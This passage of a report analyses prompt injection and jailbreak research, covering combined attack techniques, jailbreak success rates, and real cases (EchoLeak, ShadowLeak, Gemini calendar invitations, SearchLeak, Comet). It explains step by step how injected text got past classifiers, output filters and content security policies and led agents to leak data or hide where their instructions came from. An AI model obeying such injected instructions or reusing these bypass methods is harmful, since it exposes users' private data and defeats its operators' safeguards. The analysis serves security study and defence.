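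## Does combining techniques make an attack stronger?

The argument for combining techniques is that each one can get past a different control. A malicious email may face a person who could notice something odd, a filter that scans the message, the model's own training, and a check on the model's output. Encoding can get an instruction past a classifier that cannot read it, but the agent still needs a reason to obey. A convincing pretext may provide one, but it won't stop the recipient from noticing the text. An attacker might therefore use invisible styling to hide the text from the recipient, encoding to get it past the filter, and an ordinary-looking office procedure to persuade the model. To get past a check on the output, the attacker can ask for the answer in Base64, as Wei and colleagues did in their 2023 jailbreaks.

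*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers write injections, lists six things an attacker can change while the request stays the same: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason given to comply, the situation, and the form of the response. Each needs a different defence. For example, decoding text before checking it counters an encoded instruction, but not a false claim to be the user's manager. The system has to verify that claim outside the prompt.

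Attackers combine techniques in practice. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, and the median template used three techniques. They also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attempts against its defences. Obfuscation, which they define to include rewording and translation but not text hidden by styling, appeared in 69% of the competition templates and only 5% of the benchmark ones. This suggests that people who had to get past a filter thought obfuscation was worth using. But only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this and another competition achieved their goal, and the labels record how often attackers used a technique, not how much it helped.

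### The costs of extra layers

Each layer of encoding gives the model another chance to misread the instruction. If a model undid each of three encodings correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would recover the instruction only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

Splitting an instruction has a similar drawback, since the agent has to put the pieces back together. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tested fragmented injections on seven models with email, GitHub and Slack tools. GPT-5.6-Luna never carried out the attacker's goal, and five of the seven models never did so in the email tasks. The highest average success rate in any of the three settings was 41%, for Gemma-4-31B on GitHub. An adaptive attack in the same paper succeeded between 65.8% and 90.5% of the time on four models, so a persistent attacker could achieve higher rates than the fixed fragmentation method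 did.

Complex attacks may also degrade a model's answers less as models improve. Earlier research found that a jailbreak could make a model's answers worse, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

Even an addition in plain language can make an attack less effective. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), an injection that correctly named the user and the model succeeded 4.1% more often, but wrong guesses slightly lowered its success. An attacker who emails a stranger's agent can usually find out the user's name but often has to guess the model.

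Obfuscation can also help reveal an attack, as the tag characters did in the October invoices. But it may make attacks harder to catch for detectors that read a model's internal activity. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) measured how far apart attacked and normal runs of an agent were along one fixed direction in that activity. The gap shrank as the attacks became more obfuscated, although other features of the activity might still distinguish attacked runs from normal ones.

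### FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations

In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million combinations that FAR.AI's 67 primitives allow. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, assembled the other 500. The tests used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

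To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. They tested the combinations that worked on at least half of these with 24 more, and ran only those that passed this second round on all 72. A combination counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests. The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain.

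| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-built combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is the spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. A second estimate assumes the attacker needs only one jailbreak in a particular domain and screens candidates cheaply, and it doesn't count near-duplicates. Outside biology, this estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is over $14,200 for biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

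The red-teamer's combinations worked far better than random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-built combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. Timm and colleagues also compared the success of random combinations with and without each primitive. The five primitives the red-teamer favoured most all raised the success rate, while five the red-teamer left out made almost no difference or lowered it, so adding techniques indiscriminately is a poor strategy.

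But the study doesn't show how much of the success came from combining techniques, because it mainly compared combinations with each other. Its baseline was the 360 requests without a jailbreak, each tried ten times. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one. Jailbreaking clearly mattered, but a single good core strategy might have had much of the same effect.

Working combinations may still exist against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though none turned up in 1,000 random trials. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 combinations in a pool of 100 million. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Still, these two models withstood a broad, low-effort search that succeeded many times against the other two. Timm and colleagues attribute this resistance to more than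 a year of work on layered safeguards.

### Many attempts with chained encodings

FAR.AI allowed only one transformation in each combination because chained transformations tend to produce text that the model cannot parse. Two years earlier, in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) had written 20 reversible transformations, including Base64, Morse code and reversed words, and chained them at random. The prompt explained every step and gave a worked example, so the model did not have to guess the encoding.

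A single random chain of transformations had a low success rate. Huang then made up to 25 attempts at each of 320 harmful requests and counted a request as jailbroken if any attempt worked. On this measure, the attack succeeded on 84 to 91% of requests across five Claude and GPT-4o models. Trying the 20 transformations one at a time gave comparable results, so Huang inferred that an average chain may be about as effective as a single transformation.

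The high success rates therefore seem to come from the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, an 8% chance of success on each would give an 88% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts ($1 - 0.92^{25} \approx 0.88$). Chaining helped mainly by supplying thousands of different attacks to try.

Both Huang and FAR.AI studied harmful requests in chat. Neither ran the model as an agent or tested whether it would obey a stranger over its own user. Making 25 attempts is also harder when attacking an agent by email, because the attacker usually can't see the result and each failure is another chance for someone to notice the attack.

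### Experiments with agents

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of combining techniques in an agent. The attacker runs a tool server that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to software. The attacker uses one tool's description to instruct the agent to complete the user's task and then, before answering, to send a record of the exchange to the attacker's logging tool.

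The instruction can have up to four parts. The order names the logging tool and tells the agent to call it. The trigger specifies when to call it, the justification gives a reason such as compliance, and the pressure presents the step as compulsory. Hu and colleagues tested these parts separately and together on GitHub tasks, with GPT-4o as the model. The last column below gives a simple prediction, made by adding the gains each part produced on its own.

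| Parts of the instruction | Best attack success rate | Rate if separate gains simply added up |
|---|---|---|
| Order alone | 12.4% | |
| Order and trigger | 26.0% | |
| Order and justification | 29.8% | |
| Order and pressure | 27.1% | |
| Order, trigger and justification | 57.6% | 43.4% |
| Order, trigger and pressure | 62.4% | 40.7% |
| Order, justification and pressure | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| All four | 66.8% | 58.1% |

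Adding parts made the attack stronger, but some combinations helped more than others. The trigger combined with either a justification or pressure worked better than expected from their separate gains. Justification and pressure together did worse than expected, perhaps because both are reasons to comply and the second adds little to the first. This fits the original argument for composition, that techniques strengthen each other when they serve different purposes.

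The scoring probably exaggerates the trigger's effect, though. An attack counted only if the logging call came directly after the last legitimate call and before the answer, and the trigger is the part that specifies this timing. If an agent made the call too early, the attack would have leaked data but still counted as a failure. The rates are also the best among several wordings, with only three prompts for each. The fourth part added 4.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between prompts.

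Extra techniques add little when a model already obeys simple injections. Claude Sonnet 4 made the logging call in 99.5% of GitHub runs, both with injections that followed the four-part template and with those that didn't. A combination can also fail almost every time if its parts don't suit the task. A ready-made baseline called Combined Attack succeeded in 4.3% of the GitHub runs with GPT-4o, compared with an average of 62.6% for the four-part template.

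*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an automated attacker that aims to use one technique per injection. The paper leaves deliberately combining techniques to future work, but it does compare single techniques with a composite attack from AgentDojo, a widely used test of how agents handle prompt injection. The composite poses as the user, wraps the message in an official-looking tag and adds a step to the task. With 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B, rewriting this composite succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios, while working through the single techniques succeeded in 42.9%.

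On a different benchmark, IPI Arena, the single techniques did better, breaking 14 of 41 scenarios, while rewrites of the same composite broke 12. The composite probably did better on AgentDojo largely because it was written for that benchmark. The single-technique injections that worked there were short, with a median of 31 words.

Better wording may help an attacker more than adding another technique. In *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), GPT-4o refused all ten types of openly worded injection. When the web page instead presented the same leak as, for example, a mandatory integrity signature, the strongest wordings succeeded 100% of the time.

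These experiments mostly concern the content of the instruction. It is less clear whether hiding or encoding the instruction adds anything to a good pretext, and in Graves's tests of invisible text, more aggressive wording had mixed results. To isolate the effect, an experimenter would need to give the same agent the same instruction in four forms (plain, hidden, encoded, and both hidden and encoded) with a working filter in front of the agent. Without the filter, encoding could only weaken the attack or leave it unchanged, unless the encoding also got around the model's own training.

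### Four controls that each miss one attack in ten

Suppose an organisation has four controls, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, then of 10,000 attacks about 1,000 get past the first control, 100 past the second, 10 past the third and one past all four ($0.1^4 = 0.0001$). Together the controls would stop 99.99% of attacks, although each alone stops only 90%.

Independence means that getting past one control makes an attack no more likely to get past the next. Without that assumption, the probability that all four miss is

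$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)\,P(M_4 \mid M_1, M_2, M_3)$$

where $M_i$ means that control $i$ misses the attack, and the bar means "given that". If the controls share a blind spot, for example because none of them decodes tag characters, an attack that gets past the first will probably get past the rest. In the extreme case the last three terms are all 1. The four controls then miss 1,000 of the 10,000 attacks, no fewer than one control would.

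The calculation is even less useful when an attacker designs a single input to pass all four controls. The 10% figure is an average over a set of test attacks, and this input is not a random draw from that set, so the figure no longer applies to any of the controls. If the attacker's techniques gave the input a 90% chance of passing each control, it would pass all four about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$), even if the controls were independent. A single email exploiting EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could get past several controls in succession.

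Two controls together may also catch more attacks than they would if they failed independently, because a technique that gets an attack past one control may trigger the other. For example, invisible characters can hide suspicious words from a keyword search but trigger a rule that looks for invisible characters.

Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, shows how much depends on the assumption. The paper gives a success rate of 97.6% for obfuscation combined with an emotional appeal, but this is a calculation and not a measurement. Wang found that 76% of obfuscated prompts and 44% of emotional ones passed a simulated filter, and combined the two rates as

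$$P_A + P_B - P_A P_B + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is an assumed "synergy bonus", about 0.11 in this case. Without the bonus the formula gives 87%, which is the chance that at least one of two independent messages gets through. A composite attack is one message. If the filter reacted to each feature independently, the message would have to escape on both counts, and the chance would be $0.76 \times 0.44$, or 33%. The true figure depends on whether the encoding also hides the emotional wording from the filter, which only a test of the combined message could establish. Wang also counted a prompt as successful once it passed the filter, whether or not a model would have followed it.

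Controls are more likely to fail independently if they examine different things. Two filters that read the same email may well miss the same attacks. A rule that lets the agent send mail only to addresses the user has approved doesn't depend on the email's content, so no encoding or pretext can change which addresses it allows.

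## How have email and document assistants been exploited?

EchoLeak, a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case of one email getting past several controls in turn. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. Any one of these, working as intended, would have stopped data from leaving without the user clicking anything.

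### How the EchoLeak email reached the model

Copilot answers an employee's questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the employee's mail, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context along with the question. Outsiders can't query Copilot, but they can email an employee, and the software then searches that email too.

The attacker's first problem is to get the email into the search results. The researchers' own account, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains this by supposing that Copilot uses a vector database, which it may or may not do. Such a database stores each passage as a list of numbers, a vector, and passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between a question $q$ and a passage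 $c$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

The software returns the passages with the highest scores. A short email has one vector, so only questions close to its subject will retrieve it. Software typically splits a long email into chunks, each with its own vector. At least one chunk of the email reaches the model if

$$\max_i \cos(q, c_i) \ge \tau$$

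where $\tau$ is the score needed to get into the results. Adding chunks on new subjects can only raise the left-hand side. The researchers therefore laid out their email as a series of guides to personnel matters, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions under each heading. Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

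The researchers also considered obfuscation here. Swapping or adding a few characters can move a passage's vector a long way while leaving the text readable to a capable model. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, which produce these vectors, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But to spread altered copies evenly across likely questions, an attacker needs to know the product's embedding model, and the researchers didn't know Copilot's. They used plain headings instead, which were easier and worked well enough.

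At this step, Copilot put an outsider's text into the same context as the company's internal documents. Retrieval worked as Microsoft had designed it, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that matches each step to the defence it got past, still counts this as a failure of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs.

People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee never has to open the email or click on anything. However, the attack does depend on ordinary use of the assistant. In the two technical accounts, the employee has to ask Copilot something before it retrieves the message, whereas *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning the user's email in the background.

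### Why the classifier missed it

Microsoft's cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA) classifier was supposed to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The email got past it without any encoding. The attacker phrased the instructions as though they were meant for the employee and never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI. Business emails often ask people to gather information and put it somewhere, so the classifier had little to distinguish this one from legitimate mail.

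Ravia blames a shortage of good training data with real examples of injected instructions, which can come in any subject, tone or language. The invented audit procedure that He and colleagues used against the PromptArmor detector exploited much the same weakness.

Goldman, Reddy and Gujral all call the email's instructions "hidden," which might suggest white text or invisible characters, but Ravia describes neither. An employee who opened the message could presumably have read all of it, and might have been suspicious of a long, repetitive guide to personnel policy from a stranger. But the attack didn't require anyone to open the email.

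The email did stand out in one way, because its instructions asked for the most sensitive information elsewhere in the model's context, including other documents and earlier messages. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and considers it the attack's main warning sign, because an email from outside the company should not be able to draw on data from inside it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a commentary on the research, Willison (2025) doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own name, since similar thefts had already turned up in a dozen products.

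Willison seems right about the history, but Ravia's argument for the term is more practical. Programmers gave "stack overflows" a separate name from other buffer overflows, and the narrower category helped them build a specific protection. A check for outside text that refers to inside data might be similarly useful, but it would also flag legitimate email, such as an outside accountant's request for last month's payroll file.

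### How links and images carried the data out

The attacker also needed a way to receive the data that Copilot had read. Web servers normally log the addresses that browsers request, so if an address contains a password, the server's owner can read the password in the log, even if the server sends nothing back. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the injected instructions made it build a web address containing the data and include that address in its answer to the employee.

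Copilot's link filter should have prevented this. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text format that the chat page converts into formatted text, links and images. The filter removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only the usual format, in which the address comes directly after the link's text. Markdown also has a reference format, in which the address appears separately, like a footnote. The filter missed links written this way, but the chat page still turned them into working links.

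At this point the employee still had to click a link. Markdown has the same two formats for images, and the filter had the same gap for them. A browser loads an image as soon as the page displays it, so if the answer contained an image at the attacker's address, the browser would send the data without a click.

The last obstacle was the *Content Security Policy* (CSP) on Copilot's page, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, so the browser refused to contact it. But the list had more than two dozen entries, mostly for Microsoft's own services, and some of these services would fetch another web address on request. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation.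 The browser asked Teams for the image, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. A CSP can't block that second request because it restricts only the browser.

The Superhuman attack also used an image address on an allowed domain, but it needed no relay. Willison explains that the address pointed to the attacker's own Google Form, and Google Forms stores data sent in an ordinary request for a web address.

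The EchoLeak email also kept Copilot from revealing where its instructions came from. Copilot normally refers to the messages it has used, but the email included a request that its "recipient" not mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot obeyed. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more alarming than what looked like a broken image.

The email therefore counts as a composite attack, even though it hid nothing from a human reader. Its headings improved its chances of retrieval, its business wording got it past the classifier, and the link format got the data past the output filter. The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the retrieved documents and details such as the user's name. That is less than the whole mailbox, but Copilot had selected the documents for their relevance to the employee's current work.

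### How Microsoft fixed EchoLeak

Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025, after spending about three months studying how Copilot worked. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finalised its patch in May. Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The problem was publicly disclosed on 11 June. Gruss thought the process was slow, and attributed this partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them.

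No exploitation came to light. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected. The public record for CVE-2025-32711, reproduced by GCVE (2025), includes a 14 June entry from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". Much of this assurance rests on Microsoft's word, since outsiders would have had few ways to check other companies' Copilot sessions.

In the same record, Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5. Both scores reflect an attack that was easy, needed no account and required no action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft assumed that the flaw could affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and allow some tampering with data.

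Aim's publications differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Microsoft may have added this option with the fix, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches introduced settings of this kind. With the option on, Copilot would also ignore a lot of useful business email from outside the organisation.

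### ShadowLeak and data sent from OpenAI's servers

The ShadowLeak attack, which the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, used both concealment and encoding. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that gathers material from many sources and writes a report. The victim had connected Deep Research to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an ordinary-looking email with instructions hidden in its HTML as tiny or white-on-white text. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions* gives an example subject line about action items for a restructuring package. When an employee asked ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to summarise the day's email or research a topic in the inbox, the agent also read the hidden text. It then found the employee's name and address in other messages, converted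 them to Base64, added the result to a web address the attacker controlled, and opened that address with its browsing tool. It did this without asking for confirmation or displaying anything unusual.

Radware needed many attempts to make this reliable. A simple instruction with a plain web address worked about half the time. It worked much more often when the researchers made the request sound urgent and renamed the address to resemble a compliance service for looking up employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* adds that they disguised the request as a legitimate one from the user, specified the browsing tool, told the agent to retry several times and asked for the Base64 conversion. With all of these changes, the success rate reached 100%.

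Neither account reports the number of runs or separate tests of each change, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Retrying may explain much of the increase, as it did in Huang's tests of chained encodings, although an agent that has treated the request as suspicious will probably do so again.

The agent used Base64 to encode the stolen data before sending it, whereas in the October 2026 invoices the attacker encoded the instruction to the agent. Encoding the data would have hidden a name or street address from a check that searched outgoing web addresses for personal information without decoding them. It may also have made the agent more willing to send the data, because a string of letters and digits doesn't look like personal information. Infosecurity Magazine lists the encoding among the changes the researchers made to get the agent to send the data.

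The encoding wasn't needed to get past the victim's own company, which could not see the leak. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the employee's browser requested the image, so the company's network could at least record a connection to Teams. Infosecurity Magazine puts AgentFlayer in the same category. The security company Zenity presented this set of attacks at the Black Hat conference in 2025. One of them used invisible instructions in a document to take data out through ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

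Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so in ShadowLeak the emails went from Gmail to OpenAI, and the stolen data went from there to the attacker. The employee's computer exchanged only normal traffic with ChatGPT. A company firewall or list of permitted websites could not have blocked the leak, because the data never crossed the company's network. OpenAI's control failed when its browsing tool opened a web address that came from a stranger's email and had private data attached.

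A company could have prevented the attack by not connecting Gmail to the agent, and OpenAI did fix the problem, so Radware goes too far in calling the attack "impossible to prevent". The malicious email would normally have remained in the mailbox as evidence of the attack, and a company that knew what to look for could have searched for it. Finding the email would not have shown whether the agent had followed its instructions.

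Radware recommends removing hidden text from email before an agent reads it. This would have removed the instructions in ShadowLeak as Radware built it, but not those in a visible message like the EchoLeak email.

Radware (2025) says it reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in August without announcing the fix, and acknowledged it in early September. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

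### Calendar invitations that control devices

An injected instruction can also have physical effects. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates this on Google's Gemini assistants. The attacker sends the victim a Google Calendar invitation with an instruction in the event's title. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar tool returns the titles, and the instruction enters the model's context. Gemini can also control devices through Google Home, so the researchers were able to use the attack to switch on a boiler and open a window's shutters.

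To delay the harmful action, the invitation included an instruction for Gemini to wait for the user's next message, such as a word of thanks, before calling the Google Home tool. Gemini therefore read the untrusted content in one turn and used the tool in a later one. A safeguard that looks for both in the same turn will miss the connection, because in the later turn the assistant appears to be answering its own user, even though the injected instruction is still in its context.

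The calendar attack needed no encoding. An event title is long enough to hold an instruction, and people are used to accepting or ignoring invitations without inspecting them. The user did have to ask about the calendar and then reply, but both are ordinary things to do with an assistant.

The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios in which attacks entered through emails, shared documents or invitations. Some went beyond Gemini and opened other applications on the victim's phone, for example to stream video of the victim. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks, based on likelihood and harm. People sometimes mistake this figure for an attack success rate. After Google was told of the findings, it introduced specific protections, and the researchers reassessed the remaining risks as very low to medium.

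### SearchLeak and a link that contained a prompt

A year after EchoLeak, a different research team got data out of Copilot through another allowed Microsoft service. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds material in a company's email, calendars and files. The attack required one click from the victim.

The attack started with a link to Microsoft's own site. Search pages commonly accept a query in the web address, so a link can open a page of results. Copilot's search page did this too, but it immediately ran the query as a prompt to the model. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link and send it by email or any messaging service. A filter that checks links by their domain would have found a genuine Microsoft address.

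The instruction reached Copilot in the place reserved for the user's own request, rather than in a retrieved document or message, so this isn't quite an indirect prompt injection. Training a model to distrust text from tools would not have covered this instruction, and a classifier that examines only retrieved content would never have received it. The attacker had to apply the standard encoding for web addresses but didn't need to disguise anything.

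The instructions made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put the subject line of an email into the address of an image. As a safeguard, Microsoft wrapped Copilot's answers in a code block, which makes a browser display an image tag as text instead of loading the image. But the software added the code block only when the answer was complete, while the page displayed the answer as the model produced it. The browser therefore requested the image, and sent the subject line with the request, before the code block was added. This kind of flaw, in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first, is called a *race condition*.

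The page's Content Security Policy still limited where the browser could load images from, but it allowed bing.com, so the attack used Bing as a relay, much as EchoLeak had used Teams. Bing's search by image fetches a picture from any address the user supplies. The browser sent its request to Bing, whose servers then requested the attacker's address, which contained the subject line.

The list of allowed sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included bing.com. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak evidently had not removed every allowed service that would fetch an external URL at anyone's request. Varonis therefore advises companies to treat any such service on their lists as a possible route for leaking data.

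Some services put one-time security codes in email subject lines, so an attacker who steals a subject line may obtain a code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often remain valid for several minutes, which may be long enough for an attacker to use one. Varonis's worked example extracts a subject line, but Varonis argues that the attack could also have reached message contents, meeting details and files, since Copilot searches with all of the user's permissions.

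Varonis had used the same kind of link before in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. The Next Web reports that Microsoft received the details in August 2025 and patched the flaw in January 2026, but that the technique later worked in the enterprise product, which was supposed to have stronger protections. Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and fixed it on its own servers. It rated the flaw critical, although the score was only 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click. Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use.

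### The email attack on Manus

An attacker who misleads an agent with more tools can do more than read data. Manus is a general-purpose agent that carries out tasks on a computer in the cloud. In *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 2 October that Salt Labs researchers had found a way around its guardrails with an attack that began with one email.

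An attack on Manus could do a lot of damage because the agent has broad access. Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* describes an agent with full administrative control of its virtual machine, unrestricted network access, and connections to services such as Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub and the payment company Stripe. In EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the attacker had to wait for the employee to ask the assistant something. Manus can start a task when an email arrives, so an attacker might not have to wait.

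An earlier finding shows how an injection could turn this access into control of the machine. According to Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, an injected instruction could make Manus open one of its machine's network ports to the public, because Manus didn't require the user's approval first. The machine also ran a web-based code editor, whose password was in a local configuration file. An outsider who obtained both the public address and the password could have logged in to the editor.

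These accounts explain why an email to Manus can be dangerous, but not which tool the Salt Labs attack used, whether its email hid or encoded anything, what the user had to do, or how Manus responded.

| Case | Entry point | Obfuscation | Tool or feature abused | What the user had to do | Vendor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email found by retrieval | None; ordinary business wording | Automatic image loading, relayed by Teams | Ask Copilot a question | Microsoft changed its servers by May 2025 |
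| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Email in a connected Gmail account | Instruction in hidden HTML; stolen data in Base64 | The agent's browsing tool | Ask the agent to work on the inbox | OpenAI fixed it in August 2025 |
| Calendar invitations, Google Gemini | Title of a calendar event | None; delayed action | Google Home and phone applications | Ask about the calendar, then reply | Google added specific protections |
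| SearchLeak, Copilot Enterprise Search | Query inside a link to Microsoft's site | Only standard web-address encoding | Copilot's search and image loading, relayed by Bing | Click the link | Microsoft changed its servers before disclosure in June 2026 |
| Salt Labs attack, Manus | Email | – | – | – | – |

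## How have browser agents been exploited?

Most email and document assistants can reach only the services that someone has connected to them, but a browser agent can use any website where the user is logged in. Some of these agents are complete browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, are extensions that a user adds to an existing browser. All of them can open and read pages, click buttons and fill in forms.

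### What a browser agent receives

A browser agent learns about the web through several inputs, and an attacker can write in each of them.

| Input | What it contains | Who can write in it |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | The words on the page, sometimes including words a visitor can't see | The site's owner, and anyone whose comment or message the page displays |
| Page structure | The page's buttons, links and form fields, with identifiers the agent uses to click them | The same people, if the agent mistakes their text for a real button |
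| Screenshots | A picture of the page, including any words in its images | The same people |
| The web address | In some products, a question or command for the assistant | Anyone who can get the user to open a link |
| Browser history | A record of the pages the user has visited | A site that can add false entries |

Browsers normally keep websites apart. When a user logs in to a webmail site, the browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session, and sends it with later requests to that site. A malicious page in another tab could try to exploit this by loading the inbox in the background, but the *same-origin policy* prevents a script on one site from reading what another site returns. The policy doesn't restrict the user, who can open the inbox, copy a message and paste it anywhere. An agent operates the browser as the user does and, as Cohen (2025) notes in *In-Browser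 LLM-Guided Fuzzing*, has the user's privileges on every site. It can therefore read an instruction on one site and carry it out on another without any script breaking the policy.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the results to two older attacks. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script to run inside a trusted site's page, where the browser treats it as the site's own. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the victim's browser send a request to a site where the victim is logged in. Websites can block forged requests by requiring a secret value from their own page, which the malicious page can't read. An agent that opens the real page and submits the real form sends that value automatically.

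### A Reddit comment that led to the user's email

Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated the problem on Comet in the summer of 2025. The attack in Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, Brave's account of the research, began with a comment on Reddit. The comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it. The user opened the Reddit post and pressed Comet's button for summarising a page. Comet gave the model the page's text, including the covered part, without separating it from the user's request. The agent then took four steps:

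1. It opened the user's account page on Perplexity's site and read the user's email address.
2. It entered this address on a Perplexity login page, so that Perplexity emailed the user a one-time code. The instructions used a variant of Perplexity's domain that the browser treated as a different site, which got around the existing login.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
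4. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker could then read the reply and take over the victim's Perplexity account. The attacker didn't need to control any of the websites or run a server to receive the data.

Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" here. The policy still stops hostile scripts, but this attack did not need any. The control that failed was inside Comet, which visited other sites and posted publicly in response to a request for a summary. In He and colleagues' terms, this was a control-flow attack. A summarising feature that could not open Gmail or post on Reddit could not have carried it out.

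Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. On 13 August the problem appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. Later testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

### Faint text in screenshots

Comet also lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib), published that October, describes an attack on this feature. Brave's researchers wrote instructions in faint light-blue letters on a yellow background, which a person would probably not notice. Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model with the user's question, and the agent used its browser tools as the instructions directed. The researchers suspected that Comet used OCR but couldn't check because its code isn't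 public.

The words in this attack were present in the original image, but with too little contrast for most people to see. Removing hidden HTML elements would not have helped, because the words were part of the image. In the image-scaling attack on Gemini CLI, by contrast, the words appeared only after the software shrank the picture.

Brave reported this flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and disclosed it on 21 October. Its timeline lists no fix.

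The researchers found a different weakness in the Fellou browser. It showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated a page's visible text as trusted input. Fellou sent the page to its model whenever the user asked it to go there, so the user didn't have to request a summary. A defence that looked only for concealed text would have missed this attack. Brave had told Fellou about the weakness in August, and again the timeline lists no fix.

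### CometJacking and commands in a web address

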